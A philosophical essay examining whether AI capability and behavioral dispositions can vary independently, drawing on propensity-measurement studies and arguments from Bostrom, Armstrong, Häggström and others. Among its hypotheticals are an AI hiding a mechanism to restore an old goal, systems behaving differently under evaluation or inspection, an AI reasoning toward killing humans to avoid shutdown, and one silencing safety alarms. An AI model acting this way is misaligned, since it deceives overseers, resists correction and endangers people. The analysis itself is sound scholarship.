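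A language model can also be right for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. Their test for whether a model is trying to add is whether its answer changes when the tester changes the numbers and stays the same when the tester only rewords the question. The model that always answers 57 fails when the tester changes 23 to 24.

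Harding and Sharadin would measure a capability by giving the model many problems under various conditions, discarding the answers that were not attempts, and finding the success rate among the rest. Suppose a system is given 100 problems at difficulty 3, attempts 50, and gets 44 right. Its success rate is 44/50, or 0.88, instead of the 0.44 it would be if all 100 problems counted. The measurement becomes less trustworthy as the number of attempts falls, and they advise caution about models that rarely try.

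Harding and Sharadin apply their account to models tuned with human ratings of their answers. A tuned model produces far less hate speech, but unusual prompts or a little further training can bring it back. They conclude that tuning makes the model much less likely to *try* to write hate speech, without much affecting how well it would do so if it tried. They treat a content filter as a mask, because the filtered product cannot produce the blocked material but the model inside it still can.

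The test for trying is less reliable when a system makes regular errors. For example, a system might always answer with one more than the correct sum. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so every answer counts as an attempt and the tester concludes that the system cannot add. The underlying definition handles this case better because it depends on the best explanation of the answers, and "it adds correctly and then adds one" is a better explanation than "it tries to add and fails". But the tester has to think of that explanation, and a system might hold back in a much less regular way. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior cannot always show what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to look inside it.

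Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model tuned so successfully that it would never try to produce hate speech under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, but they think it more natural to say that the tuning has removed the ability. This is an old problem for accounts of human ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that treating an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying faces some of the same difficulties. One possible repair requires that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the agent. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for a language model, an action's availability depends on the probability of the corresponding output.

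The dispositional version of the thesis benefits from counting a system as able to do something only if it has some probability of trying in some circumstances. Without this requirement, a robot that only twitches might count as superintelligent because it would do wonderful things if it tried. But the requirement also means that a strong enough propensity never to attempt something removes the capability to do it. For example, a system with no probability of trying to write hate speech in any circumstances would count as unable to write it.

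A critic could object that "trying" brings back goals, which the dispositional version was meant to avoid, if we must know what a system's outputs aim at before we can measure its capability. Harding and Sharadin write that it does not matter whether their condition deserves the name "trying", and they take no position on whether models are agents. But changing the word would not help, because the explanation of an output would still have to mention an end. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in goals also returns. The system whose answers are one too high may be a perfect adder aiming at wrong answers or a slightly faulty adder aiming at right ones.

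I would not say this defeats the definition, but it does limit what the dispositional version can claim.

The required aim is limited to the task at hand. A system answering an addition question aims at that one sum, but it need not want the sum for its own sake, keep the same aim for the next question, or rank the possible states of the world. Even a pocket calculator counts as trying to add under Harding and Sharadin's test. The dispositional version of the thesis therefore requires ends of some kind, but not final goals.

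### Propensities with an ideal band

More capability normally helps with a task, or at least does no harm, but a system can often have too much of a propensity as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a system with a moderate attitude to risk chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

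They therefore give each task an ideal band, which is the range of a propensity that allows success. If θ is the system's level of the propensity and the band runs from l to u, the probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first σ is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. In the three-bet example, the risk-aversion band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, which the method adjusts to the width of the band, a system at −1 succeeds with probability 1, a system at 1 with probability 0.54, and a system at 3 with probability 0.04. If u is infinite, no θ is too high, and the formula becomes the ordinary rising curve for a capability.

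A band describes how a propensity affects success at a task, so it leaves out propensities that don't affect success. For example, a system can prefer red to blue to any degree and still get a perfect score on most arithmetic tests. Such propensities are the easiest to combine with any level of capability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten language models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability would matter little. They then used system prompts (standing instructions) to push each model toward each of seven levels, from −3 to +3.

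The measured propensity usually followed the prompt. The correlation between the two was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose introversion hardly followed the prompts (0.12). Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, even when the prompt urged it to do the opposite. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it resisted the instruction or was too weak to follow it, so "can't" and "won't" can be hard to separate for propensities as well.

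They also asked whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They used 360 new questions, each with an accompanying text that contained the answer for only half of them. They trained a statistical classifier on 18 ratings of the abilities each question demanded, then added ratings of the propensities it called for. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would earn 0.5. For models with a neutral prompt, the average score rose from 0.673 to 0.689 when they added ratings for ultracrepidarianism, and to 0.693 with ratings for all four propensities.

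A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, that were not designed to measure propensities. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark missing from its training data, adding propensities raised its score by 0.019 on average, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). When its training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been due to chance.

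Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that capabilities and propensities together predict success better than either does alone, although every comparison in the body of their paper is with capabilities alone. The gains are small, but they support treating propensities as a separate influence on test scores. We cannot tell from them whether more capable systems tend to have different propensities, because the classifiers compared questions, not systems.

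### A battery of 28 propensities

Four propensities are too few for a disposition profile, and few people worry about one of them, a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, agreeableness, altruism, Machiavellianism and benevolence. The profile lists propensities separately instead of combining them into a single scale from bad to good. For example, cooperativeness and competitiveness are separate entries because an agent can be high in both, as in team games, or low in both.

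GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice items to fit particular bands. A later model, GPT-5.1, then judged the band for each item without seeing the intended one. Its answer matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Benevolence, the propensity that matters most to the orthogonality thesis, had some of the worst results, with 12.8% matching exactly and 64.4% within one level. The battery also takes its notion of benevolence from a 1992 list of human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and that notion may not match a propensity to avoid harming others when incentives favor harm.

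These figures show only how well the items agree with their scoring guides. The paper does not measure the propensities of any AI system, and it leaves testing the guides' quality to later experiments. It also acknowledges that some proposed additions, such as creativity and curiosity, might turn out to be capabilities.

The scoring guides show how much an extreme propensity can interfere with success. In one item, a system manages a local power grid that a surge is about to destroy, and a neighboring system offers to pool their capacity to save both grids. A system at the lowest level of cooperativeness refuses, to keep its independence, and loses the grid however much it knows about electricity.

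## Which combinations of capability and disposition are possible

The dispositional version of the orthogonality thesis, in its possibility reading, is the following claim:

More or less any possible level of capability could occur in the same system as more or less any possible disposition profile.

This wording is a reconstruction. It keeps Bostrom's "more or less" and follows Yudkowsky in claiming only that one suitable system exists among all possible designs. The definitions of capability and propensity come from Voudouris and colleagues, with Harding and Sharadin's condition that a system's capability is how well it does when it tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* comes close to the claim when it mentions "a multiplicity of profiles" that vary both capabilities and propensities, but it only invites researchers to consider such combinations, some of which might be impossible.

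The most interesting cases are highly capable systems. Armstrong restricts his version of the original thesis to highly intelligent agents because it is easy to make an agent less intelligent. A reader who commented on his draft proposed calling this version an "Upscalability thesis", which says that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. For dispositions, the equivalent claim is that if a system with some profile is possible, so is a much more capable system with that profile.

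### Building a system by cases

A simple construction makes the claim plausible. Sort all the histories a system could face into capability tests, such as a problem in organic chemistry, and everything else, such as a message from a lonely customer. Let S be a policy that does superbly on the tests, and let D be any policy with the chosen profile. Then define a new policy:

π(h) = S(h) if h is a capability test, and D(h) otherwise

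The new policy solves the chemistry problem as well as S does and treats the customer exactly as D does. The two parts can always be combined because a policy specifies what to do after every history, including those it would never have produced. For example, D specifies what to do after a perfect chemistry exam, even if D would have failed the exam.

This avoids the problem with the simplest restatement of the thesis, in which fixing the policy also fixed the level of intelligence, so nothing was left to vary. The earlier example of a system with two actions, two percepts and three steps has 21 histories. If 10 of these are capability tests, a policy that matches the skilled policy on every test must choose the same actions at those 10 but can choose either action at the other 11. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, such policies.

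In his draft, Armstrong similarly suggests that engineers could combine agents with different goals in a single algorithm, along with some method for balancing those goals. He expects little or no loss of intelligence, because committees of two can work very well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that testers cannot uniquely identify a system's dispositions from its outputs in a sample of conditions, so two systems can behave identically throughout an evaluation and differ afterwards. The construction is a deliberate way to produce such pairs.

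The construction works only if some histories are not capability tests. Legg and Hutter's formula counts success in every computable environment, so strictly speaking it leaves no histories for D. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula assumes we can compare all environments and add them into a single measure. The construction is easier to apply if we drop that assumption and name the tasks we care about, such as chemistry, accounting and translation. We could also leave room for D by measuring something more basic than success. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the computational capacity that lets a system achieve goals, without specifying any goals.

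### When a test of skill is also a test of conduct

Some inputs test both capability and disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that has to choose the pot with more money in it. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the system fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still succeed. A system that always chooses the pot with more money, however small the difference, cannot have a preference for red that affects its choice.

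A system that takes the red pot may know that the blue one holds more money. It fails to get the most money because it is not trying to, so on Harding and Sharadin's account the failure does not count against its capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also describe a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate, so it is less likely to persuade people. That low tendency may lower its score without making it worse at predicting what would persuade them.

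For mixed inputs, we can let the profile choose what the system attempts and let skill determine how well it carries out the attempt. If A(h) is the aim that the profile selects after history h, and S(h, a) is what a skilled policy does in pursuit of aim a, then

π(h) = S(h, A(h))

This requires one body of skill to serve many different aims, but it doesn't require a final goal, because the aims can be short-lived. Bostrom makes the same assumption about intelligence when he writes that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal.

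Long tasks are harder to accommodate. Suppose a system runs a warehouse for a year and makes 200 important decisions, each with a 1% chance that its taste for gambling leads to a ruinous purchase. We would hardly notice this taste in a test of one decision, but the probability that the system avoids ruin over the year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more, relative to capabilities, in long and social tasks, but they leave this to future work.

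Splitting a long task between two policies can also spoil a plan. A skilled manager might borrow stock in March, intending to return it in April. If a policy that never returns anything makes the April decision, borrowing in March was a mistake. The skilled policy therefore has to plan around the profile's conduct. It may find another plan that works as well, such as buying the stock in March, or it may get a worse result.

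We can reach the same conclusion by imagining an excellent manager who is offered a fortune to spend a year acting exactly as someone with the chosen profile would. The manager could still predict, plan and negotiate, and would do about as well as the required conduct allowed. This adapts Yudkowsky's example of humans paid to make paperclips. A profile concerns only what a system does under given conditions, so a machine that kept up the act under *all* conditions would have the profile. If it would drop the act once it had enough power, it would have a different profile.

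### Block's lookup machine

It is easier to see how an intelligent person could act like a fool than how a fool could act like an intelligent person in every situation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could converse like an intelligent person for an hour. Two people typing to each other for an hour can produce only finitely many conversations. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second person's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

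The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games look brilliant until we learn how he produces them. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. The machine is now usually called Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many courses on the philosophy of AI begin with psychologism.

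Block's machine is an extreme case of the construction by cases, with a separate case for every conversation history. His programmers could write lines for a liar or a bully instead of Aunt Bertha, so lookup tables could combine any level of conversational skill with almost any manner of conversing. This comes close to proving the possibility reading if capability is only a matter of what a system would do, but it provides no support if capability requires real thought, because the machine doesn't think.

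The dispositional version is about success at tasks, so Block's lookup table counts as capable even if he is right that it is not intelligent. A table that could reliably design poisons would be dangerous whether or not it was thinking. This departs from Bostrom, who writes about skill at prediction and planning. Keeping the thesis about that skill would require adding that the system succeeds by predicting and planning, which would rule out the table as an example.

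A more practical objection is that the machine would be too large. Block cites an estimate by George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. Bostrom's thesis is also about logical possibility, so a defender could give the same reply. But if the thesis held only for machines too large to exist in our universe, it would be of little use to anyone thinking about AI.

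A table also fails as soon as someone asks a question that is not in it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. A more useful version of the construction therefore takes two systems that could physically exist and can handle new inputs, and adds a way of deciding which one should respond. The whole need not be much larger than its parts, as long as the sorting is itself manageable. (Whether anyone could train such a system at no extra cost is a separate matter.)

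### What "any" has to leave out

Armstrong admits that the original thesis is false if we take it literally. The dispositional version needs more exceptions than his, because a disposition can affect almost anything a system does.

Some dispositions are part of what makes a system capable. A doctor who never revises a first diagnosis will be wrong whenever the early symptoms mislead her, however hard she tries. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) lists persistence, consistency and risk tolerance as propensities that researchers could measure alongside capabilities. Capability still depends partly on persistence, because a system that abandons every task after ten minutes cannot do any task that takes it an hour. Dispositions vary with conditions, though, which narrows this exception to the orthogonality thesis. A student who drops her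 homework after ten minutes but works all night before an exam is often lazy, but she can still do the work. A tendency to give up or ignore evidence conflicts with capability only if it remains when the system is trying its best.

The thesis also can't hold for every disposition about how to reason, because some styles of thinking rule out some levels of capability. Yudkowsky excludes goals such as making paperclips for some final reason *other* than valuing paperclips, because they dictate how an agent must think as well as what it must achieve. Such goals are odd enough that excluding them loses little, but many common dispositions, such as being intuitive, methodical, skeptical or open-minded, are partly about how someone thinks. Many of these traits are compatible with great skill, but a system that settled every question by tossing a coin could not be a good doctor.

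Other dispositions refer to the system's own intelligence. Armstrong's examples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, such an agent would soon lose its intelligence, and Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The equivalent for behavioral dispositions is a system that damages its own memory whenever it notices that it has learned something. A system that only pretends to be stupid is not a counterexample because, as Block observes, an intelligent being who perfectly feigns stupidity still has the capacity to respond sensibly.

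Armstrong also rules out goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to consult. A system could not follow a behavioral profile that complex and still respond in time. A profile that gave an arbitrary, patternless response to each of Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations would need a separate entry for every one, and no physical system could store it. Nearly all the profiles that we could define mathematically are like this. The commenter on Armstrong's draft makes a related point about goals, which is that if there are uncountably many of them, any language can express only a vanishingly small minority. "More or less any" therefore has to mean any profile that someone could describe in a manageable space and that a system could follow in a manageable time, rather than most profiles.

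Finally, some conduct requires competence. A nurse who reliably comforts frightened patients has to notice their fear, which may be difficult if they are hiding it. A thermostat cannot notice fear, so it cannot be kind in this way. Bostrom makes a similar exception for very simple systems, because an agent needs processing power to connect its motives to its decisions. We can separate the nurse's skill at noticing fear from her tendency to help once she notices it, but a system that never noticed fear would never show that tendency.

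This exception applies only to systems that lack the skill. Because of it, Armstrong's remark about making agents stupider does not fully apply to dispositions, since a stupider nurse may lose the disposition along with the skill. Upscalability still holds, because a system that already notices fear can keep noticing it as its other abilities improve. The exception covers cruelty as well as kindness, since a torturer who plays on his victims' fears also has to know what frightens them.

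### A chemist, a teacher and a mathematician

A brilliant chemist could be indifferent to harm, since none of the exceptions applies. Most questions in chemistry, including how poisonous a substance is, can be answered without caring about anyone. The chemist does need to avoid blowing up the laboratory, but wanting to finish the experiment is reason enough for that. Humans have come close to this combination. Armstrong's list of scientists includes Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

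An expert teacher who always lies is a harder case, because teaching well takes both knowledge and honesty. If "always" means in nearly all circumstances, the combination is possible. The teacher might lie to every class except when an inspector is watching, and then teach superbly. But if the teacher has no chance of telling the truth under any conditions, then on Harding and Sharadin's stricter reading the teacher lacks the ability to teach honestly. The teacher could still know the subject thoroughly and be expert at predicting what pupils will believe, which make up most of the skill needed for both teaching and misleading.

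Pupils could learn from a teacher who always lies, as long as they know that every answer is a lie. They could reverse the answers to yes-or-no questions and learn as much as they would from an honest teacher. This doesn't work for most other questions. If they ask which of the eight planets is the largest, a lie rules out only one.

A mathematician who never checks a proof can still be a strong one, but only by making far fewer mistakes, so this combination seems to fall only partly under the exception for dispositions that make a system capable. Suppose that each step of a proof has a 1% chance of containing a mistake. A proof of 100 steps is then correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If checking catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the figure rises to about 90%. A mathematician who makes a mistake in only one step in a thousand also gets about 90% of these proofs right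 without checking. Never checking does rule out abilities that consist of checking, such as refereeing other people's proofs.

These cases suggest that we can judge other combinations by asking whether the disposition would still hinder the system if it were trying to succeed at the task. Indifference to harm doesn't interfere with chemistry, but a habit of never checking makes long proofs harder to get right unless something else makes up for it.

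### Every environment or some environment

The possibility reading leaves open where the capable system with the chosen profile is supposed to exist. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, draw a distinction that helps here. Their strong orthogonality thesis is that in *any* environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible. (Yudkowsky uses the same two words for a different distinction.)

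One argument against the strong thesis uses a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips. Its programmers grow afraid of it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it would keep the promise once it was powerful. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would. Later it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, but by then it has no wish to harm them.

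Miller and colleagues argue that a machine may have reason to change its goal, and not just its behavior, because other agents may be able to see the goal itself. If a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you unless your values change, good behavior will not save you. They expect no such pressure when one AI is far more powerful than everyone around it, and some changes when it has a few powerful neighbors. They suggest that AIs among many fierce competitors might come to have nearly the same utility function, the one best suited to survival. They argue from stories and game theory, without data, and say their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AI.

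The dispositional version, as stated above, is a weak thesis in their sense, because one suitable system anywhere is enough to make it true. Their argument also works differently for dispositions, because a profile already covers what a system would do in different environments, so moving the system need not change its profile. For example, a machine that treats equals fairly and exploits the weak has the same profile with either group, although anyone who saw it only among equals would think it fair.

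In the paperclip story, the AI worries after its rise to power that its earlier self may have installed a hidden mechanism to restore the old goal once this was safe. If the earlier self did so, the AI's dispositions would have been dangerous throughout, even while its utility function gave full weight to human wishes. People who deal with such a machine need to know whether it has the mechanism, and they might not learn this from a description of its current goal.

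The environment affects which combinations of capability and disposition last. If everyone can recognize a cheat, a system that always cheats may find nobody willing to work with it, even if it is as skilled as its rivals. Its owners may also retrain it or switch it off. So it is false that every combination could survive in every environment, but the thesis doesn't depend on that if it is read as a claim about which combinations are possible.

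### Whether the remaining claim is trivial

With so many exceptions, the thesis may look empty. A critic could say that its defenders have excluded every disposition that interferes with capability, then claimed that capability is compatible with the rest. The critic would be right if the defenders added an exception whenever someone found an impossible combination.

The thesis avoids this if its defenders specify the exceptions in advance and say whether moral conduct is one of them. They hold that indifference to other people's suffering is not a failure to check one's work or respond to evidence, does not prescribe a way of reasoning, and is simple enough for a machine to have. Some philosophers would disagree. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth's argument showed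 how all agents must in fact behave, the indifferent chemist would be impossible and the dispositional version would be false in the cases that matter most.

Armstrong mentions such views in reply to the charge that the original thesis is too obvious to need defending, and some people still hold them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for example, recently claimed that intelligence is bound up with an organism's needs. If that were true of every possible mind, some curiosity or interest in survival might be among the dispositions that are part of capability. But the chemist could have both and still be indifferent to harm.

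Armstrong also defends a weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of AIs that people could actually build. Capability constrains persistence, attention to evidence and much else about how a system works, so the corresponding claim about whole disposition profiles is too strong. A better version is that capability puts little constraint on how a system treats others when that treatment doesn't affect how well it can do its tasks.

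Anyone who denies even this has to defend a very strong claim. Armstrong points out that if no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a society would fail to build such an agent even with a million years and vast resources. In the case of the chemist, the denier would have to claim that this society could build a machine that knew which compounds were poisonous, but that every machine good enough at chemistry would care whether people drank them.

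## Whether the dispositional version still blocks the inference from intelligence to benevolence

People who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind usually rely on an argument like this, even if they never spell it out:

1. Enough intelligence brings knowledge of right and wrong.
2. Anyone who knows that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it.
3. Motives govern conduct.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine will behave benevolently.

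Under the utility-function version of the orthogonality thesis, knowledge does not guarantee any particular motive. A machine could know everything there is to know, perhaps including what is right, and still have making paperclips as its final goal. This version does not challenge the claim that motives govern conduct. Häggström, for instance, rejects the idea that an AI could revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve.

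The dispositional version contradicts the conclusion. If a highly capable system can lack any propensity to help others or avoid harming them, then at least one of the premises is false of that system. We can see this without deciding whether the machine has knowledge or motives. But someone who finds all three premises convincing will want to know which one is wrong, and they can't work that out from the thesis alone.

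It helps to restate the premises in terms of behavior. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of the abilities of language models, defines moral judgment as the ability to evaluate moral situations, for example by detecting harm and weighing principles against each other. It defines moral motivation as consistency between the principles a model states and its outputs in different contexts, and moral implementation as carrying out a moral decision despite fear, risk or opposition. These correspond closely to the three premises. The taxonomy counts all of them as skills, but whether a system sticks to its principles under pressure depends on incentives, so by the definitions of Voudouris and colleagues only moral judgment is clearly a capability. (Consistency is also a poor test of goodness. A bully who preaches that the strong should take what they want, and lives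 accordingly, is perfectly consistent.)

The inference from intelligence to benevolence requires that having a capability also gives an agent certain propensities. This is not generally true of people, since a student can get full marks in an exam on the ethics of bribery and then take bribes.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, a machine with no desire to avoid doing wrong could believe that poisoning people is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Bostrom welcomes this support for the orthogonality thesis but gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

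One is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs supply. This carries over easily to dispositions. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily comes with "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it, and stronger motives can outweigh a minimal one. Suppose a system goes through with a profitable but harmful deal with probability σ(g − m), where g is the pull of the profit, m is the pull of its judgment that the deal is wrong, and σ is the same rising curve as before. If g is 6 and m is 2, the probability is 0.98. Without the judgment, it would be 0.998. The judgment does motivate the system, as the internalist says, but it makes almost no difference to what the system does. A habit acquired in training could outweigh the judgment in the same way as a desire.

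Bostrom next suggests that a highly intelligent agent might not have the motivating beliefs. It could be superb at planning but lack a separate faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Whether this helps the dispositional version depends on which tasks count toward capability. A system could excel at chemistry and accounting without any moral beliefs. But if its capability includes advising people on moral problems better than any human could, it must at least produce the right answers, and a defender would have to argue that these answers don't express beliefs. That argument brings back questions about what is inside the system, which the dispositional version was meant to avoid.

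Bostrom's alien system, which has nothing like beliefs or desires, suits the dispositional version best. Hume's question doesn't arise for such a system, and the dispositional version doesn't have to define what would count as the system's final goal. It only requires that the system's conduct could be harmful.

### Harm without desire, and good aims with bad conduct

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, consider a defender of the thesis who says that an AI might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it, or no motivation at all. They ask whether such a machine is possible and, if so, whether it would endanger humanity. They add that this defender has abandoned orthogonality. That seems right for the utility-function version, because an AI without motivation has no final goal to combine with its intelligence.

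The dispositional version can still block the inference from intelligence to benevolence, because a system can do harm without wanting anything. A chemistry system that answers every question as accurately as it can, whoever asks, would give a workable plan to someone who asked how to poison a reservoir. Müller and Cannon could fairly call this misuse, which they accept is a serious danger, and say that they were discussing machines beyond human control. But a system can also do harm that nobody asked for. If a city lets a machine run its waterworks, and the machine tends to silence alarms that interrupt its schedule, people may drink contaminated water even though neither the city nor the machine wanted them to. This example doesn't show how far such a system would go to stay in control.

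The restatement also covers systems with good goals and bad conduct. Suppose a medical system aims at its patients' health by any reasonable test. It changes its advice when the symptoms change, and it ignores irrelevant details such as which company sponsors the clinic. But it tends to agree with whatever an insistent patient has already decided, so a diabetic who insists on giving up insulin might die. On Häggström's definition of goals, we would have to say that the system aimed all along at something like "health unless the patient insists" rather than at health. The dispositional version lets us describe the weakness without redefining the goal. It also shows a gap in the argument for benevolence, because someone who proved that intelligence brings good goals would still have to show that a more knowledgeable medical system is less inclined to give in to its patients.

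### The case that moral understanding must change conduct

The opponents' best response is to deny that anything could truly understand morality and still ignore it. Yudkowsky calls this position "universalist moral internalism", the view that rightness by definition motivates anyone who understands it. He contrasts this with a view he thinks is more common among philosophers, which is roughly that when I call an act right, I am partly claiming that it motivates *me*.

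Häggström argues that morality would restrain a superintelligence only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is skeptical of it, but accepts that it would defeat most of his case if true. He also admits that his argument that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine could have a stable goal of that kind.

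Parts of the Tall Order are fairly popular. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. In the same survey, 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism and 45% toward its rival, externalism. If acceptance of realism and acceptance of internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also attach a condition to the claim that moral judgments motivate people, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not meet it.

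*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, and an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whatever its designers wanted. But the paper also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. An AI that was a genuine moral agent could presumably break moral laws too, so knowing them would not guarantee that it obeyed them.

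In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The essay argues that, in the same way, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It considers the reply that the machine might be good only at achieving its goals, and answers that the machines people fear are dangerous because they can reason about anything. It would be strange, the essay argues, if a machine could master calculus and understand why there cannot be a married bachelor but miss the moral facts. The essay adds that humans have reasoned their way out of some of their instincts, even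 though evolution built them to breed.

The essay also objects to defending the thesis by imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer. We can just as easily imagine someone who rejects evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, yet we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a machine must be possible because we can imagine it.

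Parfit's example, however, supports the essay's argument less than it seems to. Parfit stipulates that the man's choice does not result from any false belief. The man knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain, so more intelligence could not correct his beliefs about the operation. It might show him that future pain on a Tuesday gives him a reason to avoid it, but he would still have to respond to that reason. The argument therefore needs something like universalist internalism as well as moral realism. The essay concludes cautiously, giving the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds and putting the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

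Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who understands moral theory very well but is never moved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, only that the professor makes genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. On this account, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and it does not predict how intelligent beings will behave. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can reply that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

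His reply shows that "moral knowledge" is ambiguous in the original argument. If it means the ability to answer moral questions correctly, then intelligence probably does bring it, but the professor shows that it need not motivate. If it means a state that necessarily motivates, then a machine could pass every test of capability without having it. The argument works only if a single kind of knowledge both comes with intelligence and motivates. The ambiguity is enough for the dispositional version to block the inference, because that version counts the professor as capable on either meaning.

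Being moral also doesn't guarantee being benevolent toward humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that if the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it. So even if knowledge of morality did govern a machine's conduct, we would need to know what morality requires before concluding that the machine would be benevolent toward humans.

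### Intelligence that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. They accept each claim under its own sense of the word, but argue that the two cannot be combined to show that AI threatens human survival.

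Müller and Cannon say that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A foot soldier has to find good ways to carry out an order, but a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine would need this wider view to become a threat to humanity. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realizes it cannot win if someone turns it off, and concludes that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They ask why the program could realize this but could never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, and write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary."

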